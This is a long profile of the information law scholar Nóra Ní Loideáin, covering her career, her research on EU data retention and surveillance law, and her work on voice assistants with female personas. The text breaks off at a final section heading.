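# Nóra Ní Loideáin: Information Law Scholar and Director of the Information Law and Policy Centre

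## Education, appointments and the Information Law and Policy Centre

Nóra Ní Loideáin, whose name also appears as Nora Ni Loideain, is an Irish legal scholar who works on privacy, data protection and state surveillance in European law. She directs the Information Law and Policy Centre at the University of London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. Her main subject is data retention, the legal duty on companies to store customers' data so that police or intelligence agencies can ask for it later. She wrote her doctorate on it and returned to it in a 2025 book, *EU Data Privacy Law and Serious Crime*. She has also applied human rights and data protection law to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa and to police use of facial recognition. Since 2019 she has sat on a Home Office committee that advises on biometrics and forensics.

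### From Galway to London

Her current University of London staff profile, *Dr Nóra Ní Loideáin*, lists a BA, an LLB and an LLM in public law, all from the National University of Ireland, Galway. Before she became an academic known for writing about the limits on what police may collect, she held two posts in the Irish legal system. She clerked for the Supreme Court, a job that *Nora Ni Loideain*, an openDemocracy author page from her Cambridge years, describes as legal researcher. She was also a legal and policy officer for the Director of Public Prosecutions, whose office decides whether to bring charges in serious criminal cases.

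Her PhD is from the Faculty of Law at Cambridge. In her thesis, she examined whether legal protection against covert surveillance had kept up with technology and regulation, according to *Dr Nora Ni Loideain*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. She published on the subject from 2011 and held the doctorate by January 2017.

She stayed on at Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher on the Technology and Democracy project at CRASSH, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. The project aimed to use historical comparison to examine the claim that the digital revolution is unprecedented, and to study how new communications technology affects democratic society. In December 2015 and April 2016 it sent Parliament written evidence on the Investigatory Powers Bill, which became the UK's main surveillance statute. In the same years she taught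 as an affiliated lecturer in the Cambridge law faculty and as a visiting lecturer on the master's module in privacy and information law at King's College London.

The Information Law and Policy Centre announced Ní Loideáin as its next director in January 2017, and she took up the post that May, succeeding Judith Townend. She already had a connection to the Centre. Its profile of her, *Dr Nóra Ni Loideain*, lists the report of a Centre working group on the Investigatory Powers Bill, published in February 2016, among her evidence to policymakers.

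She has been director throughout, but her academic title differs between web pages because many of them are old. The UK Parliament's *Dr Nóra Ni Loideain* lists her as a Lecturer in Law in January 2021, when she gave oral evidence to a parliamentary committee. A 2024 conference biography, *Dr Nóra Ní Loideáin*, lists her as Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor). By November 2025 she was Reader in Law, the title given in the programme for that month's Centre conference and in her university profile, which mentions her reappointment to the Home Office committee in 2026. A reader in a British university ranks just below a full professor. The University of London equates the title with Associate Professor, which is why that phrase appears beside both Senior Lecturer and Reader.

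### The Centre and its programme

The Centre opened in spring 2015. It is a small academic unit within a national legal research institute and has no regulatory powers. It runs seminars, an annual conference with a public lecture, and a blog on which outside academics comment on new cases and bills. It also publishes policy reports, including one on the Online Safety Bill, and takes research students and visiting fellows.

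The Information Law and Policy Centre initially focused on traditional areas of information law. In an early description of its interests, the Centre listed data ownership, privacy and confidentiality, freedom of information, legal publishing, the preservation of legal records, and the regulation of the internet and social media, but not artificial intelligence (AI). Events held before Ní Loideáin arrived covered similar subjects, with sessions on freedom of information, open justice and the government's Prevent programme against radicalisation. Two of the Centre's seven current research themes have AI in their titles, one on AI and the humanities and the other on AI and data governance.

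The change began within months of her arrival. Her first annual conference, on 17 November 2017, was about children and digital rights (Information Law and Policy Centre, 2017). Three days later the Centre held an event called "Co-existing with HAL 9000", after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Centre's list of past events also shows seminars on emotion detection and on AI in the judiciary in February and March 2018, and one on women and AI in March 2019, years before ChatGPT made AI a popular topic for law conferences.

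The 2018 annual conference, "Transforming Cities with AI", was the first devoted to AI. The speakers used the term mostly to mean smart cars, predictive policing, cameras and automated decisions in public services. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *ILPC Annual Conference and Lecture 2018* (2018) gives a full account of the day. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the lecture, called "data ethics" a misnomer because only the people who handle data can behave well or badly. Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, complained that so many bodies shared oversight of facial recognition and number plate cameras that they amounted to "a murder of regulators". Ní Loideáin took an unusual approach to predictive policing in her own talk, asking how AI might improve the oversight of such systems and the safeguards on them under the EU's data protection directive for police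 and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. In the closing session, the speakers argued for enforcing existing laws before rushing to write new ones.

By 2025, that last concern had become the subject of the whole conference. The conferences in between covered digital rights and then risk. The Information Law and Policy Centre invited Robert Spano, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights, to lecture at the 2023 conference, "Human in the Machine: Digital Rights and AI". For the 2024 conference, "AI and Power", the Centre's *ILPC Annual Lecture & Conference* listing announced a lecture by the technology scholar danah boyd on "Interventions Not Solutions in an Era of AI Policymaking".

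The tenth annual conference, "Regulating AI in a Changing World: Oversight and Enforcement", took place on 20 and 21 November 2025, with the first day in London and the second online. The Information Law and Policy Centre (2025) listed practical topics: automatic logging of what a system does, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output, class actions, whistleblowers, testing by independent attackers, and "sandboxes", in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. The announced speakers included the head of enforcement law at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and Helen Dixon, who had been Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner for ten years. The programme listed Ní Loideáin to open the event (Information Law and Policy Centre, *ILPC Annual Conference 2025*, 2025). Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and a former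 police chief superintendent, gave the annual lecture on the benefits and risks of AI for law enforcement and criminal justice (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, *ILPC Annual Conference 2025*). On the second day, eight speakers compared approaches to AI legislation. The Future Lawyer Blog described the mood that day as "overwhelmingly positive" and noted a recurring idea that legal rules might be built into AI systems themselves.

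In August 2026 the Information Law and Policy Centre's website still listed the 2025 conference as the latest, and its recent posts included no call for papers for 2026. The Centre had posted the calls for its 2024 and 2025 conferences by early August of those years.

The director of a centre this size has a good deal of influence over who speaks at its events, so the choice of speakers gives some indication of her method. In 2018, regulators, police officers, company lawyers and campaigners shared the platform, and the keynote panel she chaired included a lawyer from the data analytics company Palantir and the head of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. It is much harder to tell how much the events changed policy.

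### The journal, BAILII and South Africa

In 2024 Ní Loideáin became joint editor-in-chief of *International Data Privacy Law*, where she was already an editor. The peer-reviewed journal, from Oxford University Press, publishes research on data protection law in and beyond Europe. That May she and the data protection scholar Orla Lynskey published an editorial there, "Entering the next phase". Her earlier pieces in the journal include a 2018 article with five co-authors on the conflict between EU data protection law and national surveillance.

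She has been a trustee of the British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII) since September 2019. BAILII is a charity that publishes British and Irish court judgments and legislation online for free. Commercial legal databases are expensive, so BAILII is the practical way to read a judgment for many people who don't have access through a law firm or university. Free legal publishing was also one of the topics named in the Centre's original remit.

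Ní Loideáin has also worked in South Africa. She has been a visiting researcher at the University of Cape Town and holds a senior fellowship at the University of Johannesburg. The fellowship began in the humanities faculty, on a Media and Democracy Project listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute where she is also an associate fellow. In 2017 she published an article on Cape Town's plans to become a "smart and safe city" and what they meant for governance and data privacy.

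From 2019 Ní Loideáin's South African work focused on health data. Medical and genetic research depends on sharing large sets of very personal records, but South Africa's data protection statute, the Protection of Personal Information Act, does not make clear how some of its general principles apply to research. In 2019 she wrote with the health law scholar Ciara Staunton and others about one difficulty, broad consent, where a patient agrees once to future studies that have not yet been designed. In 2021 the group proposed that health research should have its own code of conduct, as the Act allows for individual sectors. She also edited a 2020 symposium on health research and data protection in Africa for *International Data Privacy Law*. Writing in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when pressure to share data was intense, she accepted that researchers needed wide access but held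 that emergency measures still had to be lawful and proportionate.

### Two European courts and the Article 8 test

Most of Ní Loideáin's arguments depend on the meanings of "lawful" and "proportionate" in European human rights law. Both are technical terms whose meanings two courts have worked out.

The European Court of Human Rights, usually called the Strasbourg Court after the city where it sits, applies the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and the UK remains bound by it after Brexit. People can bring a case against a state after trying all the legal remedies available in that country. The court can find a breach and order compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law.

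The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law and can strike down an EU law that conflicts with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. National courts in the EU send it questions when a case depends on EU law.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. It does not mention data protection, so the Strasbourg Court has had to develop that protection from the idea of private life. The EU Charter protects private life in Article 7 and, as a separate right, personal data in Article 8. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, EU law must give at least the same protection and may give more. Ni Loideain (2015) explained in *EU Law and Mass Internet Metadata Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Era* that both Charter rights underpin the EU rules that stop police from misusing data they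 obtain from communications companies.

For a long time, the Strasbourg court had decided many more surveillance cases than the Luxembourg court. In Chapter 5 of *A Question of Trust* (2015), his official review of British surveillance law, David Anderson wrote that Luxembourg's rulings might eventually matter at least as much, because judges could read the Charter more broadly than the Convention.

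EU law still matters to Britain after Brexit. Personal data still flows freely from the EU to the UK because the European Commission has formally found British data protection adequate. In a 2024 book chapter, Ní Loideáin warned that proposed changes to the UK's Human Rights Act, through which British courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights, put those findings at risk.

A court hearing a complaint under Article 8 ECHR considers four questions in order, and the state loses if it fails any of the last three.

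1. Is there an interference with private life? For personal data the threshold is low. Collecting, storing and disclosing it can each count, as the cases in Deka Chambers' *Defending Data Protection Claims brought under the ECHR* (2024) illustrate. A state can therefore interfere with someone's privacy by keeping a file that no official ever opens.
2. Is the interference in accordance with the law? The state needs a basis in domestic law, but a statute on the books is not always enough. People must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how officials will use them, and the rules must limit official discretion well enough to guard against arbitrary use.
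3. Does it serve a legitimate aim? Article 8 lists the permitted ones, among them national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. Governments seldom lose on this question.
4. Is it necessary in a democratic society? The state must show a pressing need and a measure proportionate to it. Judges look at how sensitive the data is, how long the state keeps it, whose data it is and what safeguards apply. They also leave governments some latitude, more in some fields than in others, and so this is where most of the argument happens.

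The Strasbourg Court applied the test in *Catt v United Kingdom*, decided in January 2019. The police held details about John Catt, a 94-year-old campaigner, including his political views, on a database of "domestic extremists". As White (2019) explains in a comment on the judgment, the Court accepted that the police had been justified in collecting the information. But it unanimously found that keeping it breached Article 8, because the data revealed political opinions, Catt was very old, he had no record of violence and no prospect of committing any, and the safeguards were inadequate.

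## Data retention and the right to private life, from the doctorate to the 2025 book

Since 2011, Ní Loideáin has written about the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 and how two European courts responded to it. The directive required phone and internet companies to keep records on all their customers, including those of no interest to the police. John Catt's case, by contrast, was about a police file on one man.

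### What the Directive required

The Directive covered landline and mobile calls, internet access, internet telephony and email. Companies had to store communications data, which excludes content but shows who was in touch with whom, when and how often, what device and type of communication they used, and where they were. Each member state chose a retention period of between six months and two years and applied its own definition of the "serious crime" for which its authorities could ask for the data.

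Governments had wanted stronger counter-terrorism powers since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005 added to the pressure, and EU legislators drafted and passed the Directive quickly. Their stated aim was to harmonise national rules so that the data would be available when investigators needed it.

Ní Loideáin pointed out that the legislators had little evidence for a two-year limit. Companies had previously kept such data for billing, for about six months on average. In its 2005 impact assessment, the European Commission suggested a maximum of one year. It warned that keeping data longer would add little for the police, cost companies more and intrude further on privacy.

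In her doctorate, Ní Loideáin examined whether the law on covert surveillance had kept up, and the Directive made that question a practical one. European law had developed around phone tapping, where police listen to a suspect's calls. It provided much less guidance on permanently storing everyone's call records and locations.

### Communications data and content

In a 2014 book chapter, Ní Loideáin criticised the Strasbourg Court for treating communications data too lightly. She argued that the judges should apply the safeguards of Article 8 ECHR as strictly when police collect records of a call as when they listen to it. She added that judges should consider how revealing the records have become when deciding whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate.

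The problem goes back to *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984), which was partly about "metering", or registering the numbers dialled on a phone and the time and length of each call. The Strasbourg Court held that giving those records to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with private life, but it distinguished metering from listening in. In 2012 the British Home Secretary was still relying on *Malone* to argue that obtaining communications data was a less serious intrusion than listening in.

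Ní Loideáin replied that later cases had weakened this argument. In *Valenzuela Contreras v Spain*, the Strasbourg Court found an interference and said it did not matter whether the police had only used metering. In *Copland v United Kingdom* (2007), it found a breach where a public employer had monitored a worker's phone, email and internet use with no law to govern it. But in *P.G. and J.H. v United Kingdom* (2001), the Court accepted the police's use of phone billing data.

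Her best example of what the records can reveal is Malte Spitz, a German Green politician who asked his mobile phone company for the data it held on him. Ní Loideáin reported that the company had recorded his location and phone use more than 35,000 times over six months, enough to reconstruct his movements and contacts in detail. The example supports equal treatment for months of data about one person, but less so when police only want to know who owns a phone number.

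The Strasbourg Court later accepted most of her argument. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber was not persuaded that collecting communications data in bulk was necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. It held that judges should assess both against the same safeguards, although the detailed rules could differ.

### Digital Rights Ireland and the Snowden effect

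The Court of Justice declared the Directive invalid in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The case combined questions from the Irish High Court and the Austrian Constitutional Court, where more than 11,000 people had joined the challenge. Top courts in several countries, including Germany and Romania, had already struck down the national laws that put the Directive into effect, though national courts cannot declare an EU law invalid.

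The judges accepted that communications data was "a valuable tool" for criminal investigations. They annulled the Directive because it went further than the fight against serious crime could justify. In her account of the judgment, Ni Loideain picked out these defects:

- The Directive applied to every person and every means of electronic communication, with no exceptions and no link to any suspected crime.
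- The retention period was too long.
- Police could obtain the data without prior approval from a judge or another independent body.
- Companies did not have to protect the data to a high standard, or destroy it irreversibly when the period ended.
- Companies did not have to keep the data inside the EU, where an independent authority could supervise them.

The ruling was the first in which the Court of Justice struck down an entire EU law for breaching the EU Charter. The annulment applied from the day the Directive came into force.

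Ní Loideáin also offered an explanation for the Court's boldness. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had given journalists thousands of secret documents about mass surveillance. Under one programme, the phone company Verizon had to hand over millions of customers' call records every day. The Court of Justice raised the question of where companies should store data, although neither national court had asked about it and the case did not depend on it. Ní Loideáin took this as a strong sign that Snowden's revelations had influenced the judges. She also cited a consensus among internet policymakers and scholars, and the *Google Spain* judgment of May 2014, in which the same court let people have some search results about themselves removed.

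This is an inference, and the judges did not mention Snowden in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The inference is most persuasive on the storage point. The other defects don't need this explanation, because the Irish court had sent its questions in 2012 and national judges had been making similar criticisms for years. *Google Spain* is evidence that the Court took privacy seriously, but it did not concern state surveillance and doesn't show why the Court took that view.

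Her reading of the storage point was also partly an inference. The Court was discussing data held under the Directive, but Ní Loideáin concluded that it had made "data sovereignty", meaning storage within the EU, a general part of the Charter right to data protection, and so a requirement for data retained under any EU law. She noted that some commentators went further, thinking the judgment might prevent any transfer of personal data to bodies outside the EU.

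### How her expectations held up

Her article came out on 30 September 2015, while *Schrems* was still pending. The case concerned Safe Harbor, an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States, and the complaint relied on Snowden's disclosures. She wrote that the Court might leave the EU's legislators to repair Safe Harbor or might take a "more emboldened approach". Six days after publication, the Court struck Safe Harbor down.

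*Schrems* also limited her point about data sovereignty. The Court allowed transfers to countries whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so personal data does not have to stay in the EU. Her point still held for communications data that companies keep for the police. In *Tele2 and Watson* (2016), the Court repeated that companies must keep this data within the EU.

*Tele2 and Watson* was the high point for opponents of retention. Many national retention laws had remained in force after the Directive was declared invalid, and Sweden and the UK were defending theirs. The Court held that member states could not order general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, even serious crime, but could order targeted retention, for example of data linked to particular people or places. Ní Loideáin had predicted that *Digital Rights Ireland* would impose strict standards on future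 EU legislation, and the Court now applied similar standards to national laws.

From 2020 the Court allowed more exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided that October, it let states order general retention for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It also permitted general retention of internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify a connection, to fight serious crime. A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment in April 2024 extended this to ordinary offences, including online copyright infringement, provided that companies store the addresses separately enough that nobody can use them to build a detailed picture of a person's life. Ní Loideáin's 2015 article expressed confidence in strict limits on mass retention, which fits the rulings up to 2016 better than the later ones.

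The Strasbourg Court took a similar middle course. In 2015 Ní Loideáin described the claim in *Big Brother Watch* that it is inherently disproportionate to intercept communications in bulk merely because they pass through transatlantic cables. The Grand Chamber rejected that claim in 2021 but found that the old British system had breached Article 8, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants.

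She also criticised a planned EU directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. The draft allowed retention for five years in terrorism cases and four for serious transnational crime, and she called its proportionality "highly suspect". The EU adopted the directive in 2016 with a five-year period. The Court of Justice had annulled the Data Retention Directive, but in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) it upheld this one and interpreted it narrowly. States may keep every passenger's data for six months, and after that only the data of passengers whom objective evidence links to a risk of terrorism or serious crime. She had correctly identified retention as the directive's weak point.

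### The case for retention and her answer

The main argument for general retention is that nobody knows in advance whose records an investigation will need. If a company has deleted a victim's call records by the time police find the body, a court order cannot recover them. Targeted retention does not solve this problem when the suspect was previously unknown to police.

In 2015, while Parliament was examining the draft Investigatory Powers Bill, British law enforcement agencies made a joint submission, which the National Police Chiefs' Council summarised. They said they used communications data and related powers to protect the public, preserve life, and prevent and detect crime, and needed the law to keep pace with criminals' technology. The UK Government noted that three official reviews had agreed these powers would remain vital. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the Directive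 had also called retention valuable, but admitted that the Directive had done little to harmonise national rules.

Another argument comes from privacy law itself. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), someone had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not let police compel the internet provider to identify the person responsible. The Strasbourg Court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. A state can therefore breach Article 8 by making it too hard to identify an offender.

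Ní Loideáin called monitoring the data "essential" for security and police work, but she argues that usefulness doesn't make a measure proportionate. A government must also justify how many people the measure covers and how long it lasts, and provide proper safeguards. The data can reveal someone's religion, politics, union membership or health. She also worried that people who lose a job or a service because of a data profile may never find out, and so cannot organise against the discrimination.

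Ní Loideáin's best evidence is the Commission's 2005 impact assessment, because the Commission was proposing the law. But the assessment is evidence only against retaining data for a second year, and a blanket one-year rule would have been consistent with it. She objects to blanket rules more on principle than on any measurement of what police gain from them.

### British surveillance law and Brexit

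The Investigatory Powers Bill revived the dispute in Britain. The Bill would make companies keep "internet connection records", showing which websites people visit and on which devices, for 12 months, according to Big Brother Watch's *Investigatory Powers Bill Briefing* (2016). It also introduced a "double lock", requiring both a minister and a judge to approve a warrant. Ní Loideáin's Cambridge project sent Parliament evidence on the Bill, and in 2018 she published a book chapter on the resulting Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

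After Brexit, the Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020 preserved much of the police cooperation between the UK and the EU, including exchanges of DNA, fingerprint and passenger data. Either side can suspend this cooperation over "serious and systemic" failings in the other's protection of human rights or personal data. Ní Loideáin gave evidence on the agreement to a Lords sub-committee on 12 January 2021, recorded in the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Post-Brexit UK-EU security co-operation* (2021). She called it an "operational downgrade" for British police, but a good deal for a country outside the EU. The largest loss was the Schengen Information System, which had given officers real-time alerts about wanted and missing people.

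She spent more time on the European Commission's then-pending decision on whether British data protection was adequate. She argued that the UK would face stricter standards than EU member states do, because it would no longer get the latitude the Strasbourg Court had allowed it, for instance over bulk surveillance in the 2018 *Big Brother Watch* ruling. Outside the EU, Britain would also have to defend its intelligence agencies' powers. She thought many bulk programmes under the Investigatory Powers Act were not targeted strictly enough to meet the Court of Justice's standards. Complying with the GDPR would not be enough, and she advised the government to prepare another legal basis for police data transfers in case adequacy failed.

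Ní Loideáin was less convincing when she questioned the independence of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose judicial commissioners form half of the double lock. The government had set up a separate body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, to approve police requests for communications data, and she took this to imply that the Commissioner was not independent enough. But the Office exercises a power that the Act gives to the Commissioner, and judicial commissioners must have held high judicial office.

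The House of Lords European Union Committee used a good deal of her evidence in *Beyond Brexit* (2021). It quoted her as saying that the joint committee overseeing police cooperation was important, that "serious and systemic" was vague, and that adequacy would remain open to review. It also repeated her example of a possible failing, a Court of Appeal judgment against police facial recognition. The Home Office minister Kevin Foster had told the committee that police cooperation was "not innately bound up with" adequacy. The peers noted that the agreement has its own data protection standards, but that losing adequacy could still help to trigger a suspension. They did not share the government's confidence that the UK would meet all the conditions on sharing data.

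The Commission granted adequacy in June 2021, but the worry persisted. In a March 2022 debate on the report, a peer asked the government for an assurance that weaker data protection would not endanger police cooperation (Hansard, *Beyond Brexit*, 2022).

Ní Loideáin returned to the Lords in April 2024 for the European Affairs Committee's *Data adequacy and its implications for UK-EU relations* (2024). She reported that the UK was in breach because British law still let the authorities keep passenger records for five years, far beyond the six months in *Ligue des droits humains*, and the UK's final extension for fixing this had run out that January. Martin Kelly, a former Home Office official who had helped negotiate adequacy, defended long retention, arguing that older data helps analysts find trends and design rules for spotting suspects, though he conceded that the data becomes less useful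 with age.

The two witnesses also disagreed about the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Ní Loideáin objected that police would no longer have to log their reasons for consulting personal data, and that a general risk assessment would replace the data protection impact assessment, which explicitly considers people's rights. Kelly expected the Commission to find the changes acceptable. He said it had asked more than 1,000 questions before granting adequacy, and that the test had never required identical laws. The Bill fell when Parliament dissolved that May. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, kept the change to police logs but dropped the change to impact assessments, and the Commission renewed both adequacy decisions in December 2025. Kelly's forecast has so far been more accurate, though Ní Loideáin had warned of a risk and had not predicted a refusal.

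### The 2025 book

Ni Loideain (2025) brings this work together in *EU Data Privacy Law and Serious Crime*, published by Oxford University Press. The book compares how the two European courts have applied the right to private life to data retention. Its nine chapters cover interception, communications data, how national courts treated the Directive, how EU institutions later reviewed it, and passenger records. She also examines the Commission, which is supposed to check its own proposals against fundamental rights before legislators vote on them.

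She identifies three threats to the right to private life. One is that the two courts' standards converge on some points and diverge on others, which makes it harder for governments and citizens to know what the law requires. In *Big Brother Watch* and *La Quadrature du Net*, for example, each court accepts some mass surveillance but attaches its own conditions.

Another is the "fraught dialogue" between the Court of Justice and national courts. In 2021, for example, France's highest administrative court declined the government's request to disregard the Court of Justice, but interpreted the national security exception so broadly that most French data retention could continue.

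The last threat is the rise of the Court of Justice as the leading EU institution in data retention policy. Although the Court has often ruled in favour of privacy, it can act only when a case reaches it, and companies had been storing data under the 2006 Directive for years before the judges annulled it. Ní Loideáin therefore focuses her recommendations on how EU policymakers can better protect private life when they write retention laws.

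In its abstract, Oxford University Press calls the book "the first comprehensive doctrinal and comparative study" of how the right to private life has influenced EU retention law, and the only academic work to give a complete picture of how all the EU's institutions approach Article 8 ECHR. The first claim depends on its exact wording, because data retention already has a large literature. The press also publishes an edited volume, *Data retention in Europe and beyond*, that covers the role of the courts too. Ní Loideáin's book is more distinctive for its attention to the Commission and the legislative process.

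The book appeared while the EU was again considering data retention. In 2025 the Commission asked for evidence for an impact assessment on a new law that would make service providers keep data for criminal proceedings. The digital rights group EFF (2025) replied that general and indiscriminate retention was incompatible with European law and that any new measure must fully comply with the Court of Justice's rulings. That October Trinity College Dublin (2025) held a launch for the book, with the consultation on the agenda. The panel included Anthony Collins, a former Advocate General at the Court of Justice, and Anna Buchta, who coordinates policy advice at the EU's data protection supervisor. When the first Directive was at the same stage in 2005, the Commission favoured a one-year limit in its assessment, but the legislators allowed up to two years.

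## Voice assistants with female personas and the laws that might apply to them

By the late 2010s, speakers, watches and cars were producing data about people's daily lives, in addition to the phone and internet records that Ní Loideáin had been studying. In June 2019 she published "A port in the data-sharing storm", an article on the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that collect and exchange data. The title compares the GDPR to a port because its safeguards apply whenever a company processes personal data within its scope, and the storm is a society in which these objects gather data constantly and nothing limits who receives it or how they use it.

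By then she was already applying the GDPR to one of these devices, the voice assistant. Her co-author was Rachel Adams, an early career researcher at the Centre with degrees in law, literature and philosophy. Their argument appeared in *From Alexa to Siri and the GDPR* (Ni Loideain and Adams, 2018), a working paper that became a journal article in 2020. They asked what people might learn about women from talking to a machine, a change from Ní Loideáin's earlier work on what companies and governments learn about people.

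### How Siri, Alexa and Cortana became female

In a blog post on the research, Ní Loideain and Adams wrote that Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana all had female voices, names and characters. The designers said they had chosen names that speech recognition software could pick out easily, but Ní Loideain and Adams found older meanings in them. Siri is a Nordic name for a beautiful woman who leads you to victory, and they traced Alexa to Greek words for "defend" and "man". Cortana came from the *Halo* video games, in which she is an artificial aide with a transparent, unclothed body.

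The scripted replies are better evidence than Greek etymology, which few users know. The argument has always fitted Siri best. When a user called Siri a bitch, it replied "I'd blush if I could". Alexa thanked the user for the feedback, and Cortana's reply, "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere", was closer to a rebuff.

A voice assistant takes orders and cannot refuse them. Ní Loideáin and Adams argued that always giving it a woman's voice repeats the idea that women are subordinate to men and exist to serve them. The usual defence is that most people prefer a female voice, as Blakemore reported in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (2024). *Female Servitude by Default and Social Harm* (Ní Loideáin and Adams, 2019) treated that preference as part of the problem, because users are more comfortable giving orders to a female voice than to a male one.

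They also claimed that the harm extends beyond the user to other people in the room and to society in general. They drew on the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that technologies reproduce our biases in new ways that have material effects on us. On this view, a woman who has never owned a smart speaker can be worse off because her colleagues give orders to a female voice every day. Most of the legal case depends on this causal claim.

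### The GDPR's impact assessment

In the 2020 article, Ní Loideáin and Adams looked to the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the risk would remain high despite its safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

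Ní Loideáin and Adams wanted companies to use this procedure to examine a product's social impact as well as its effect on privacy. They argued that the EU Charter's right to data protection also serves other rights that data processing can threaten, including the right to non-discrimination in Article 21. They called the choice of a female voice indirect discrimination, because it disadvantages women by influencing how others see them.

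Suppose a company is about to sell a smart speaker in the EU with a female voice, a woman's name and a stock of jokes. The GDPR prescribes four parts for the assessment, and under Ní Loideáin and Adams's approach they might include these questions:

1. **The processing.** What does the microphone record, who can listen to the recordings, and how long does the company keep them? Does it also record children and visitors?
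2. **Necessity and proportionality.** Does the speaker need to keep a recording once it has answered? Does any function depend on a female voice?
3. **Risks to people's rights.** Could someone misuse the recordings? Could the voice, name and replies encourage people to treat women as subordinates, and how serious would that be for the user, for a child in the room and for women in general?
4. **Measures.** Should the company let buyers choose a voice at set-up, rewrite the replies to sexual insults, and check the results after launch?

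The questions about recordings are routine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants that these services would very likely need an assessment. LK Shields' *Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) explains that the devices need a significant amount of personal information to work well.

The questions about the persona are much harder to fit into the GDPR. If the company replaced the female voice with a male one, the speaker would still record the same things. A talking kitchen timer that collected no data could have the same persona and the same effect on its owner, but the GDPR would not apply to it. The regulation lists discrimination among the harms to consider, but as a possible result of data processing.

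Equality law is also difficult to apply to female voice assistants. Indirect discrimination in EU law normally means an apparently neutral rule that puts one sex at a disadvantage without good justification, such as a minimum height for a job, but Ní Loideáin and Adams themselves called the choice of a female voice "far from a neutral practice". The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so a claim against Apple based on Article 21 alone would be difficult.

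Siapka, Tzanou and Nelson (2024), who are sympathetic to the aim, found the same gap when they studied "femtech", technology for women's sexual and reproductive health. In *Re-imagining data protection*, they argued that the GDPR's focus on risks to individuals misses gendered risks to groups and to society. Some existing law helps Ní Loideáin and Adams. Most of the GDPR's provisions on risk refer to "natural persons", which can include people whose data the company does not hold, and EU regulators said in 2014 that assessments should extend to "a general societal impact". But Siapka and colleagues thought that phrase too broad to guide companies reliably. They concluded that the GDPR could fully account for gendered risks only if legislators changed it, though courts, regulators and companies could give those risks more weight now.

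It is also unclear whether an assessment would change a product. A company writes its own assessment and does not have to publish it. A regulator can demand to see it, and a court can find fault with it, as the Court of Appeal did with a police force's assessment in the *Bridges* facial recognition case. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the company considered the persona.

A large customer can make a difference by publishing an impact assessment. In 2018 the Dutch government published its assessment of Microsoft Office, and Microsoft then changed how the software collected data about its users. But that assessment concerned data collection, where the GDPR's requirements are much clearer than they are for an assistant's voice. Ní Loideáin and Adams accepted that assessments should be only one part of a wider policy. They also worried that the fight against discrimination could be neglected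 among the other interests that data protection law has to cover.

### Women's rights law and the Federal Trade Commission

In *Addressing indirect discrimination and gender stereotypes in AI virtual personal assistants*, Adams and Loideain (2019) drew on the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women, a UN treaty that requires governments to act against discrimination by private companies and against stereotyped roles for the sexes. A government that accepted their argument would have to regulate assistants or press the companies that make them to change.

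The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply directly to companies but are not binding. They call on businesses to check whether their products harm human rights and to help put right any harm they cause. Adams and Ní Loideáin acknowledged that enforcement of human rights against multinationals has been limited. The Convention is also weaker here because Apple, Amazon and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States signed it in 1980 but has never ratified it.

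Ní Loideáin also presented her work in a 2019 submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. Her University of London profile lists the United Nations among the institutions that have cited her work but gives no reference, so any influence of the submission is hard to trace.

The third route was through the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Information Law and Policy Centre reported that the two authors presented this paper at the 2019 Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Berkeley. They considered how the Commission might draw on impact assessments that cover social effects in its role as a privacy regulator, and how it might treat the female persona itself as an unfair commercial practice under its consumer protection role.

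The Commission has real power over American companies, but its legal test for unfairness fits this complaint poorly. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The injury here would fall on women in general, whether or not they are customers. Siri's users could already switch to a male voice, and Apple would count the popularity of female voices as a benefit. Under the Commission's 1980 policy statement, emotional and other subjective harms also do not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

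### What experiments have found

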